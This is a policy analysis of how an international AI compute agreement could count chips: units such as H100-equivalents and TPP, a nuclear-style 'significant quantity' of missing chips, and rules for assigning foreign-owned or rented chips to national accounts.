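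Better software can raise a chip's output without changing the hardware. According to SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), it raised the training throughput of H100s by 57 per cent in 12 months. The technology company doubleAI reported in *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) three times the peak inference throughput of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, on the same B200 chips. A treaty's unit should exclude such gains, because inspectors can't see them from the hardware and a state's account would change every time an engineer improved the code. The parties can allow for better software when they set the cap.

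Rated power is more useful for checking an account of chips than as the unit of that account. It is the easiest quantity to compare with outside evidence, because inspectors can check it against a building's electricity supply. Epoch multiplies each chip's rating by the number of chips and notes that a data centre draws roughly twice the result, since servers and cooling need power too. But a cap on power would favour whichever state had the most efficient chips. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* cites OpenAI's figure that its chip, with half the power rating of Nvidia's, has up to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt. Operators can also run many chips below their rated power.

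An agreement could limit gaming by comparing each chip with the H100 on both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth and counting the higher ratio. The H20 would then count as 1.2 instead of 0.15. A manufacturer could lower a chip's score only by cutting both, which would make the chip worse for both training and inference. This rule ignores memory capacity and the links between chips, but inspectors could calculate the score from two lines of a datasheet.

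### Two fleets in six units

Suppose State A has 40,000 H100s and 30,000 B200s, while State B has 100,000 Ascend 910Cs and 10,000 seventh-generation TPUs. The next table gives each chip's specifications. The memory figures come from SemiAnalysis for the two Nvidia chips and from Google for its TPU, while those for the 910C are the ones analysts commonly use. The H100e value for the 910C follows from ChinaTalk's estimates.

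| Chip | H100e | TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 15,800 | 80 | 3.35 |
| B200 | 2.27 | 36,000 | 180 | 8.0 |
| TPU, seventh generation | 2.3 | 36,900 | 192 | 7.4 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 12,200 | 128 | 3.2 |

Even these entries involve choices. ChinaTalk puts the B200 at about 2.5 H100e, probably because Nvidia sells versions of the chip with different ratings. A treaty would have to list each version separately.

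| Unit | State A | State B | Larger fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 70,000 | 110,000 | B |
| H100e | 108,000 | 100,000 | A |
| TPP | 1.71 billion | 1.59 billion | A |
| Memory capacity | 8.6 million GB | 14.7 million GB | B |
| Memory bandwidth | 374,000 TB/s | 394,000 TB/s | B |
| Higher of the arithmetic and bandwidth ratios | 112,000 | 119,000 | B |

Under a cap of 105,000 H100e, State A would have to give up chips and State B could buy more. A memory cap of 10 million gigabytes would reverse their positions. Each state would therefore have reason to argue for the unit that favours its own industry, even if both wanted an honest count.

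Suppose State A replaces its 30,000 B200s with 30,000 GB300s. Its total in H100e rises by about 6 per cent, to 115,000, and its TPP rises by about 42 per cent. The new fleet would match 790,000 H100s on agentic inference, by the ratio Nexithon Technologies reports.

These calculations assume the specifications are accurate. ChinaTalk warns that nobody has established how well Huawei's chips perform in practice, and it could find no specifications for some smaller Chinese manufacturers. Inspectors could test a few chips of each model, and should rate each chip by what its circuits could do with any software locks removed. Otherwise a manufacturer could lower a chip's rating with a setting that the owner later reverses.

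### National quotas in the AI Diffusion Framework

The United States made the only official attempt to set national quotas for AI computing. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could import advanced chips without a national limit, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could import almost none. Every other country received a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

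*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the cost of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion. The quota applied only to exports under US control, so it didn't cover chips from Huawei, for instance, or limit a country's total holdings. Each company that met strict security requirements could obtain a separate allowance, which rose to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

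Small orders were also exempt. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, each recipient could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. CSIS notes that these imports did not count towards the national quota, so thirty unrelated buyers could have imported more than the country's three-year quota in a single year. A treaty with a similar exemption would need to limit the total each country could import under it.

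CSIS argues that the quota would have shrunk as chips improved, since 50,000 H100s have the same TPP as about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s. The quota would have allowed fewer chips but the same peak arithmetic, so the country would have fallen behind only relative to others whose stocks were growing. For inference, the quota would have become more generous, because by Epoch's index 13,200 GB300s can do as much agentic work as 330,000 H100s, more than six times the 50,000 that the quota would have allowed.

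*Silent Saboteurs*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, warned early in 2025 that the caps could become obsolete as AI systems changed. The caps were never applied. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A copy of the export regulations that CustomsMobile, a trade-information site, checked in August 2026 still explains how to apply for chips under a country's TPP allocation. The framework is therefore a precedent for writing quotas in a common unit, but it did not test whether a government could keep the accounts.

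### Chips at the edge of the definition

Besides a unit, the account needs a rule for which chips to count. Consumer graphics cards are the most numerous chips whose inclusion is in doubt. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, is about a third as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers. It has much less memory and no fast direct link to other cards, so it is poorly suited to training large models, but a data centre can still use it for smaller jobs. The 2023 US rule was more lenient towards chips not designed or marketed for data centres, unless their TPP reached 4,800. The RTX 4090 exceeded that level, and Nvidia introduced a version for China with a TPP just below it.

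Counting every gaming card would require inspectors to check millions of homes. A more practical rule would exclude single cards in personal computers but count any installed in a cluster. The MIRI draft requires a cluster to be in a monitored facility once it reaches 16 H100s, which have about the same 8-bit capacity as 48 RTX 4090s. Large unsold stocks would also need to be counted, because a state could buy gaming cards in bulk and assemble them into clusters later.

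Older chips can also add up to a lot of computing power, so leaving out everything slower than, say, half an H100 would save work but could miss a large part of a state's stock. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 A100s, a model from 2020, which together come to some 62,000 H100e. Those chips alone would have exceeded a middle-tier country's whole quota under the Diffusion Framework. It would be safer to base the cut-off on a state's total holdings of each chip model than on the speed of a single chip.

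Epoch AI's database is too incomplete to serve as a treaty's list of covered chips. It tracks only the main AI chips of six companies, its Nvidia data start in 2022, and it doesn't explicitly account for chips that owners have retired. These gaps matter little when estimating the world total, because recent sales make up most of it, but under a treaty a state could hide its stock by holding chips that the list omitted.

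Dies that a factory has made but not yet mounted in a package can't run a model. They still need memory and a circuit board, and few companies can assemble them. Yet a state that left them out of its count could stockpile them and finish them after breaking the agreement. Since a 910C contains two dies, 100,000 loose ones could become 50,000 chips, or about 38,000 H100e. Under the IAEA's model text for nuclear accounting, full safeguards begin when material is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, and at earlier stages states mainly report exports and imports. A chip treaty could likewise record finished dies separately, by number and type, and add them to the capped total when a factory packages them.

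Spare chips should count in full because an operator can install them within hours, but spare fans, cables and empty circuit boards need not be counted. Chips in warehouses or on ships should also count, because their capacity is only temporarily out of use. Epoch already counts chips once they are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not a data centre has switched them on. A treaty would have to count them earlier, when they leave the factory, so that none could disappear from the accounts on the way to a customer.

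### Revising the unit

Any unit will become dated, as the H100 has: by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A discontinued chip can still serve as the unit, since choosing a newer one would only rescale every total by the same factor. The danger is that peak arithmetic performance stops tracking what chips can do. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li (2026) found that 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times over that year.

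US export controls on computers used a measure called composite theoretical performance until the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced it in 2006. Officials had concluded that the old measure could not keep up with new designs and treated ordinary machines the same as specialised supercomputers of greater military value. The new measure counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which suited the scientific computing of the time. Modern AI uses much shorter numbers, and Nvidia has removed most of the 64-bit capacity from its recent B300. The B300 would therefore score far below the older H100 on the 2006 measure.

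States can prepare for such changes by keeping the physical count separate from the conversion. The register would list every chip by exact model and serial number, and a published table would give each model's value in the agreed unit. If the parties later changed the formula, they could recalculate all past and current accounts without reinspecting the sites. A technical body could add each new model to the table before its manufacturer shipped it in quantity. Until then, the model could have a deliberately high provisional value, which would give the manufacturer a reason to submit chips for testing.

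Changing the values of chips already in use is harder, because a new formula could immediately put a state over its limit. The parties could agree to review the formula every two years, say. They could also let a state that exceeded its limit only because of the change keep its chips, provided it bought no more until it was back within the limit. Limits expressed as shares would need fewer adjustments. Under the Diffusion Framework, for example, American companies with a general authorisation to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing capacity in the United States, however fast chips became. But a share depends on the total, so an error in one state's account would change what every other state could hold.

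## Setting how many missing chips would matter

Once the parties have chosen a unit, they must decide how large a gap in a state's account would be serious. Companies lose, break and miscount chips, and an inspectorate that treated every missing chip as a violation would be overwhelmed. Nuclear inspectors plan their work around a threshold amount of material called the significant quantity. An equivalent for chips is easy to calculate, but under all the proposed training limits it is well below a 1 per cent error in the count of the world's chips.

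### How the IAEA chose its quantities

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. The figure for low-enriched uranium is higher, at 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because it needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. The figures allow for material lost in manufacturing.

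An advisory group of safeguards experts recommended values to the IAEA in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures go back to a 1967 United Nations document and describe how much a state would need for its first bomb.

The agency also has to decide how quickly it should notice a loss. It starts from the *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready. This is estimated at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 months for material still in spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA set corresponding *timeliness goals* of one month, three months and one year. Inspectors should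 visit often enough to detect the loss of a significant quantity within that time.

Critics have long argued that the quantities are too high. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, called for an eightfold cut, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. Cochran and Paine calculate that the same design would still have produced about 1,000 tons with 3 kilograms. In 1951 the United States tested devices containing only 1 to 2 kilograms. IAEA spokesman David Kyd conceded in 1994 that countries with weapons expertise could build a bomb with less than 8 kilograms. He said that member states set the benchmarks, and that stricter ones could easily double the $68 million the agency spent each year on inspections.

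The IAEA has not changed these values since. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) reports that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that figure. The official number therefore reflects how much inspection members will pay for as well as how much material a bomb requires.

A lower threshold can also be impossible to verify. Cochran and Paine imagine a fuel plant where 15 kilograms of plutonium stick inside the equipment each year and instruments can measure this residue to within 10 per cent. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kilograms, just under one significant quantity. If the threshold were 1 kilogram, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the operator would have to shut the plant and clean it out.

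Cochran finds the timeliness goals too loose as well. The one-month goal for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium is longer than the 7 to 10 days a state would need to make bomb parts from the metal. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thinks a month is too short for diplomats to do anything about a loss, so an inspectorate might meet its goal and still report the loss too late.

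### Deriving a quantity for chips

For an agreement that bans training above a certain size, the equivalent quantity is the number of chips that could complete the smallest forbidden run before anyone stopped it:

N = C / (r × u × t)

The number of chips needed for a run is N = C / (r × u × t), where C is the number of operations in the run, r is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is utilisation (the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice), and t is the time available in seconds. An H100 has a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so at 50 per cent utilisation it completes about 3.2 × 10²² operations in a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes about 32 chips for a year. The next table applies the formula to other limits and periods.

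| Training limit | 30 days | 90 days | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 390 | 130 | 32 | 16 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | 1,300 | 320 | 160 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 39,000 | 13,000 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 390,000 | 130,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |

The choice of limit affects the quantity far more than the technical inputs do. Published proposals for a ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so the quantity varies a thousandfold too. Halving utilisation to 25 per cent only doubles it, as does training on 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed. Newer chips reduce the number of physical chips needed (13 GB300s can do the work of 32 H100s) but not the number of H100-equivalents, which is a good reason to state the quantity in H100-equivalents.

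The right value of t depends on how the chips went missing. A state that removes chips from a declared site the day after an inspection can use them until the next count, plus however long other states take to respond. With a count every 90 days and a response within 30, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 9,600 chips. More frequent inspections would let the parties tolerate more missing chips. But they would not limit the use of chips that a state never declared, which can run until they wear out or somebody finds them. That could take more than a year, so even the one-year column may overstate how many undeclared chips a state would need.

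Chips have almost no conversion time, because a state can prepare the building, power supply and software beforehand and start the training run as soon as it has installed the chips. A completed run is also much harder to undo than stolen plutonium is to recover. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, that the largest openly available models fill only about a terabyte, and that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Inspectors would therefore have to discover that the chips were missing before the run finished.

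They would also have to watch for slow losses. The IAEA distinguishes *abrupt* diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from *protracted* diversion, in which it takes small amounts over time. A state that diverted 300 chips a month would have 3,600 after a year, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP over the following year, even if no single month's gap was alarming. Any tolerance should therefore apply to the running total of missing chips.

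### Why the quantity shrinks

The formula treats C as fixed, but better algorithms keep lowering the computation needed for a given capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an uncertainty range of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly factor of roughly two to six, and Barnett collects estimates from 3 to 60. The price of a given capability has fallen faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test, but that includes cheaper hardware and savings in running models, so it overstates the fall in training computation.

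Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which 3,200 H100-equivalents could supply in a year. If the compute required falls threefold each year, about 350 chips will be enough after two years and about 40 after four. If it falls sixfold each year, about 90 will be enough after two years, and if it falls sixtyfold, a single chip will be. A treaty that kept its tolerance at 3,200 missing chips would therefore soon permit the violation it was meant to prevent.

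A fixed schedule of annual cuts might not work well either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale, at the computing levels of 2023) to the replacement of an older type of network by the transformer, which present language models use. If progress comes in jumps like that, a schedule could be too strict for years and then suddenly far too loose. The paper also finds that gains depend on scale. A widely cited estimate puts progress over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP it may have been only about 20-fold. This is somewhat reassuring about very small computers but less so about hidden clusters, since even the lowest proposed threshold for a ban, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a hundred million times larger than those runs.

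Better hardware would make a building even harder to find, because fewer chips could provide the same computing power. The same paper assumes that chips improve 32-fold over ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, after two years, about 180 new chips would match the 350 H100-equivalents in the example.

The parties could try to slow the decline by restricting research into more efficient training, as the MIRI draft does. Barnett thinks restraint can't last more than a few months without some such restriction. But checking compliance means tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work, which would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

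### Scattered chips and violations without a training run

The formula applies even if the chips are spread across several sites. Spreading them out usually lowers utilisation, because data takes longer to travel between sites. If utilisation fell from 50 to 25 per cent, a one-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 6,400 chips instead of 3,200. Those 6,400 chips could still fit in 64 shipping containers, each with only an ordinary air-conditioning unit as an outward sign of its purpose. The significant quantity therefore has to apply to the total number of chips missing across a state, however few are missing from any one site.

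To counter distributed training, Barnett suggests that states could lower the number of chips an unmonitored cluster may contain, or limit its memory so that large models would not fit. Internet providers could also look for the traffic that a distributed training run produces, though a competent adversary might disguise it. Each of these measures leaves inspectors with more small sites to worry about or more private data to examine.

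Violations that rely on inference are harder to quantify, because there is no single run to put in the formula. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a one-terabyte model, and the MIRI draft would leave 16 undeclared. One copy may be tolerable, but thousands of copies working on the design of a more capable system might be what the agreement was meant to stop. If the parties drew the line at 1,000 copies, the significant quantity would be about 13,000 H100s, or fewer if each copy handled many tasks at once. But nobody has established how many copies would be dangerous, and the number would change with every new model.

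Barnett concludes that preventing dangerous models from being trained would be far cheaper than containing them afterwards. This is persuasive for models that don't yet exist. But if countries sign an agreement after developers have trained a model that can automate research, a tolerance for missing chips based on the number needed for a training run could be much too generous.

### Comparing the quantity with the stock

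If each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips is about as fast as an H100, a 1 per cent error in the count is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. That is six times the one-year quantity for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and more than 6,000 times the quantity for 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Training limit | One-year quantity (H100-equivalents) | Share of 20 million | What a single site of that size looks like from outside |
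|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 0.00016% | Nothing distinctive |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 | 0.0016% | Air conditioning like that of many shops and offices |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 | 0.016% | Cooling plant like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 | 0.16% | Large cooling plant and a power draw of about 32 megawatts |

With an error of 1 per cent, the account can't rule out that somebody is hiding 200,000 chips. A single state with 5 million H100-equivalents would face the same difficulty, since 1 per cent of its stock is 50,000. The required precision also rises over time unless the agreement caps the stock. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as Li measured, and the quantity that would matter shrinks threefold a year, the tolerable percentage error falls by a factor of about eight every year.

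The parties therefore face a dilemma. A tolerance of 32 or 320 chips would be low enough to matter under a strict training limit, but no inspectorate could honestly report that a large state had met it. A tolerance that inspectors have some hope of checking would have to be much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state trying to conceal a site could perhaps hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. With 100,000, it could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, 10²⁶ in 12 days and 10²⁷ in about four months.

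Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. Cochran estimates that at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the measured amount of plutonium typically differs from the recorded amount by 0.5 to 1 per cent of what passes through. He calculates that a state could remove 8 kilograms, which the IAEA defines as a "significant quantity", from a large commercial plant in about a month without the discrepancy showing in the accounts. The IAEA also uses cameras and seals, and its head of safeguards wrote in a 1994 reply to Cochran and Paine that there is some probability of detecting the diversion of any amount.

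Chip inspectors could plan in the same way, but with several quantities instead of one. In its sampling plans, the IAEA aims for a 90 per cent probability of detection in some cases and 20 per cent in others. Similarly, an agreement might require a 90 per cent chance of discovering that 100,000 H100-equivalents were missing, but accept a 20 per cent chance for 3,000. A 20 per cent chance of exposure might be enough to deter a government from a single forbidden run, but a government that expected the run to give it a decisive advantage might well take the risk.

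### How low to draw the line

Published figures for how many chips would matter differ widely. In a rough estimate of inspection costs, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Baker's reference point was PaLM, a language model that Google trained on about 6,000 chips over two months, or 1,000 chip-years. Even the lower figure is ten times that amount. By contrast, the MIRI draft requires states to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

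Baker's figure is the total number of chips a violator would need, while MIRI's is the largest single cluster that may stay undeclared. The figures are also based on different views of how much computation is dangerous. At H100 speed, 10,000 to 100,000 chips complete between 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Inspections designed to find that many missing chips would roughly suit a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, which 32,000 chips could reach in a year. Under MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same inspections would miss stocks hundreds of times larger than a violator needs. Baker's choice also makes inspection look like less work, because inspectors have to examine more chips to find a smaller number of missing ones.

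The obvious objection to the MIRI line is that 16 chips can't come close to matching the leading companies' training runs. The largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s nearly a thousand years, even if the model fitted in their memory. Those runs caused no catastrophe, so on this view the parties could safely exempt clusters of 64 chips. Even if better algorithms cut the computation needed tenfold, 64 H100s would take about 25 years to match the models of 2025.

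As a precaution, MIRI sets its ceiling far below those runs, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach it, and 64 would take six months. The objection also allows only a factor of ten for better algorithms, which a threefold annual improvement would use up in just over two years. If research really stopped, the case for 64 would be stronger.

The notes to the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website also give practical reasons for the threshold. Very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, so the rule would leave hobbyists alone. A lower threshold would be even harder to enforce. The notes say that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy, but that it is unclear whether clusters of 1,000 are, and that those below 100 would likely be difficult. They also say the treaty body might still have to lower the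 threshold to 8.

By those estimates, the choice between 16 and 64 makes little difference to what inspectors can find, because searching works badly at both sizes. It has more effect on how much computing power can legally go unregistered. Two hundred separate clusters would total 3,200 H100-equivalents at 16 each, or 12,800 at 64 each. The draft forbids owners to link such clusters, but states need only make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of loose chips, and nobody has to register those chips. Any allowance for a state's missing chips would be in addition to this exempt stock.

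The notes also discuss lowering the threshold in stages. States might have to declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those with more than 10,000 within the next thirty, and smaller ones later, as intelligence agencies improved their methods. There is a precedent in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which exempted underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. However, a state planning to cheat would know which of its clusters inspectors would ask about last, and could use the time to hide them.

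## Assigning foreign-owned and rented chips to a national account

Suppose an American company owns 10,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese AI developer. Under an agreement that caps each country's computing capacity, the chips could count towards the American, Malaysian or Chinese total. Such arrangements already exist on a large scale. Oracle, an American cloud company, and ByteDance, the Chinese developer of TikTok, have a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk calls this cluster the biggest variable in its estimate of how much computing power Chinese firms use abroad.

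The parties need a common rule that assigns each chip to one state. If Malaysia counted every chip on its soil while the United States counted every chip its companies owned, the 10,000 H100s would appear in both accounts. If the two countries swapped methods, the chips would appear in neither.

### Territory, ownership, control and use

A *territorial* rule assigns a chip to the state where it is installed, so the 10,000 would count toward Malaysia's quota. Because a chip can only be in one place, double counting is unlikely except while a shipment is crossing a border. Inspection is also simplest under this rule, since one government can both admit inspectors to the building and compel the operator to produce its records. However, a state near its quota can gain computing power by having its companies build or rent in a neighbouring country. Host states would also object to their quotas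 filling up with chips that mostly serve foreigners. Malaysia would have to refuse some of these chips or negotiate a larger quota.

Under an *ownership* rule, the chips would count as American wherever the company moved them. But the US government can't admit inspectors to a building in Malaysia, and companies can easily rearrange ownership on paper. An owner could sell its chips to a shell company in a state with room under its cap, then lease them back. Even honest owners can be hard to classify because, as Epoch AI notes, technology companies sometimes share ownership of a data centre with its developer or outside investors.

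A company's nationality also depends on how far up the chain of shareholders the parties look. Aivres, a server maker in California, is a subsidiary of the Chinese company Inspur, which the United States has blacklisted. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia in under two years. Customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers. Any servers Aivres still owned would count as American under a rule based on the place of incorporation, but as Chinese under one based on the ultimate parent.

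*Operational control* is the power to decide what a chip runs and to move it or switch it off. A rival state has most reason to worry about this power, but several parties often share it. According to Asia Times, Chinese firms using data centres in Southeast Asia either buy computing power or install their own server cabinets. A firm with its own cabinets controls the machines, while the local operator controls physical access and the power supply. The agreement would have to specify which of these powers determines the national account, and inspectors would have to read contracts to apply the rule.

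A *user* rule would put the 10,000 chips in China's account. It removes the advantage of renting abroad, provided inspectors can identify the user. They would depend heavily on the provider's records, because looking at a rack doesn't reveal who is using it. Defining the user as the company that chooses which model or program the chips run is more workable than counting everyone who sends a request. OpenAI has around a billion users, so counting them all would divide its chips among most of the world's states. The rule would also need a default for idle chips, such as assigning them to their owner.

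The best rule depends partly on what the agreement limits. A limit on chip stocks is meant to constrain what a state can do if it leaves the agreement. In a crisis, Malaysia could seize the chips or the American owner could cut off access, so the Chinese developer could not count on using them. That favours a rule based on territory or control. Under a ceiling on training runs, the developer needs the chips only until the run is finished, and can then copy the model to China. To enforce that ceiling, inspectors have to know who is using the chips.

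### How many chips the choice affects

The best public data are on who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the computing capacity it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An ownership rule would assign all of this capacity to the American account. Epoch doesn't track which country the chips are in, and its separate list of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's stock. A rule based on location would therefore be the hardest to apply from public information, although it would be the easiest for inspectors to check.

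Data on use are also thin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading American developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
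| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, less than a third of the roughly 20 million sold since 2022. The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, but they rent mainly from other American companies, so assigning those chips to the user instead of the owner would leave the American total almost unchanged.

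A user rule would raise China's total by more than half, based on ChinaTalk's median estimate that Chinese firms have remote access to about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk estimates the stock inside China at about 1.8 million. Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at about 660,000 H100e through 2025, would belong in China's account under any of the rules.

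*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates upper and lower bounds for these rentals. For the upper bound, King started with all the chips sold worldwide and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't offer cloud services, and the capacity that American AI laboratories use. That left about 9 million H100e available to rent. The lower bound, about 670,000 H100e, is the sum of the Chinese rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound if those reports are accurate. Even ChinaTalk's narrower range spans 1.2 million H100e, nearly 40 times what a state would need to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

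Individual deals vary greatly in size. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion agreement that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance are among the companies already training their latest models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can train large models on chips abroad, because of delays in long-distance communication, but training mostly requires fast links between chips in the same building, and the distance to the developer's office matters much less.

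### The American rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American export controls generally applied to shipping chips but not to renting them out. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 official opinion that the US government reaffirmed in 2014. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the exemption on 19 November and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework.

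Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, at one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

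Under a second requirement, based on territory, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the US government considers likely places for diversion. American-headquartered companies are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If it files these reports, the American company with 10,000 H100s would not need a licence for shipping them to Malaysia, but it would still need one because its customer is Chinese.

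The US rule thus uses territory, ownership and use for different purposes. An export licensing system can do this because it doesn't have to produce a total for each country. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see. A treaty with the same exemption would need a way to detect chips that switched from recommendations to training. Because the rule applies to overseas data centres, it may encourage Chinese firms to rent chips inside the United States. Tan warned in May that such a restriction would have this effect.

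Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that strictly enforcing controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdrawing the licences for H200 exports, would raise the American lead over China in computing power in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. It compares the chips installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. Because it counts by location for the United States and by user for China, any chips that Chinese firms rent in the United States are counted on both sides. A treaty could not allow this double counting, though it may be acceptable in a forecast.

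### A ledger for three states

Suppose State A has most of the world's cloud companies, State B has developers who want more chips than they can get at home, and State C hosts data centres for both. State B's figures roughly follow ChinaTalk's estimate for China, and the other states' figures are invented.

| Installed in | Owner from | User from | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 8,000,000 |
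| B | B | B | 1,800,000 |
| C | A | A | 300,000 |
| C | A | B | 600,000 |
| C | B | B | 200,000 |
| C | C | B | 200,000 |
| C | C | C | 100,000 |

Each rule divides the same 11.2 million H100e differently.

| Rule | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 8,000,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Ownership | 8,900,000 | 2,000,000 | 300,000 |
| User | 8,300,000 | 2,800,000 | 100,000 |

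If the agreement capped State B at 2 million H100e, the state could add 200,000 under the territorial rule, would be at its limit under the ownership rule, and would be 40 per cent over it under the user rule. The choice of rule matters even more for State C, whose total is 14 times as high by territory as by use. An operational-control rule could give State B a total anywhere from 2 million to 2.8 million, depending on whether a customer who rents whole servers is counted as controlling them.

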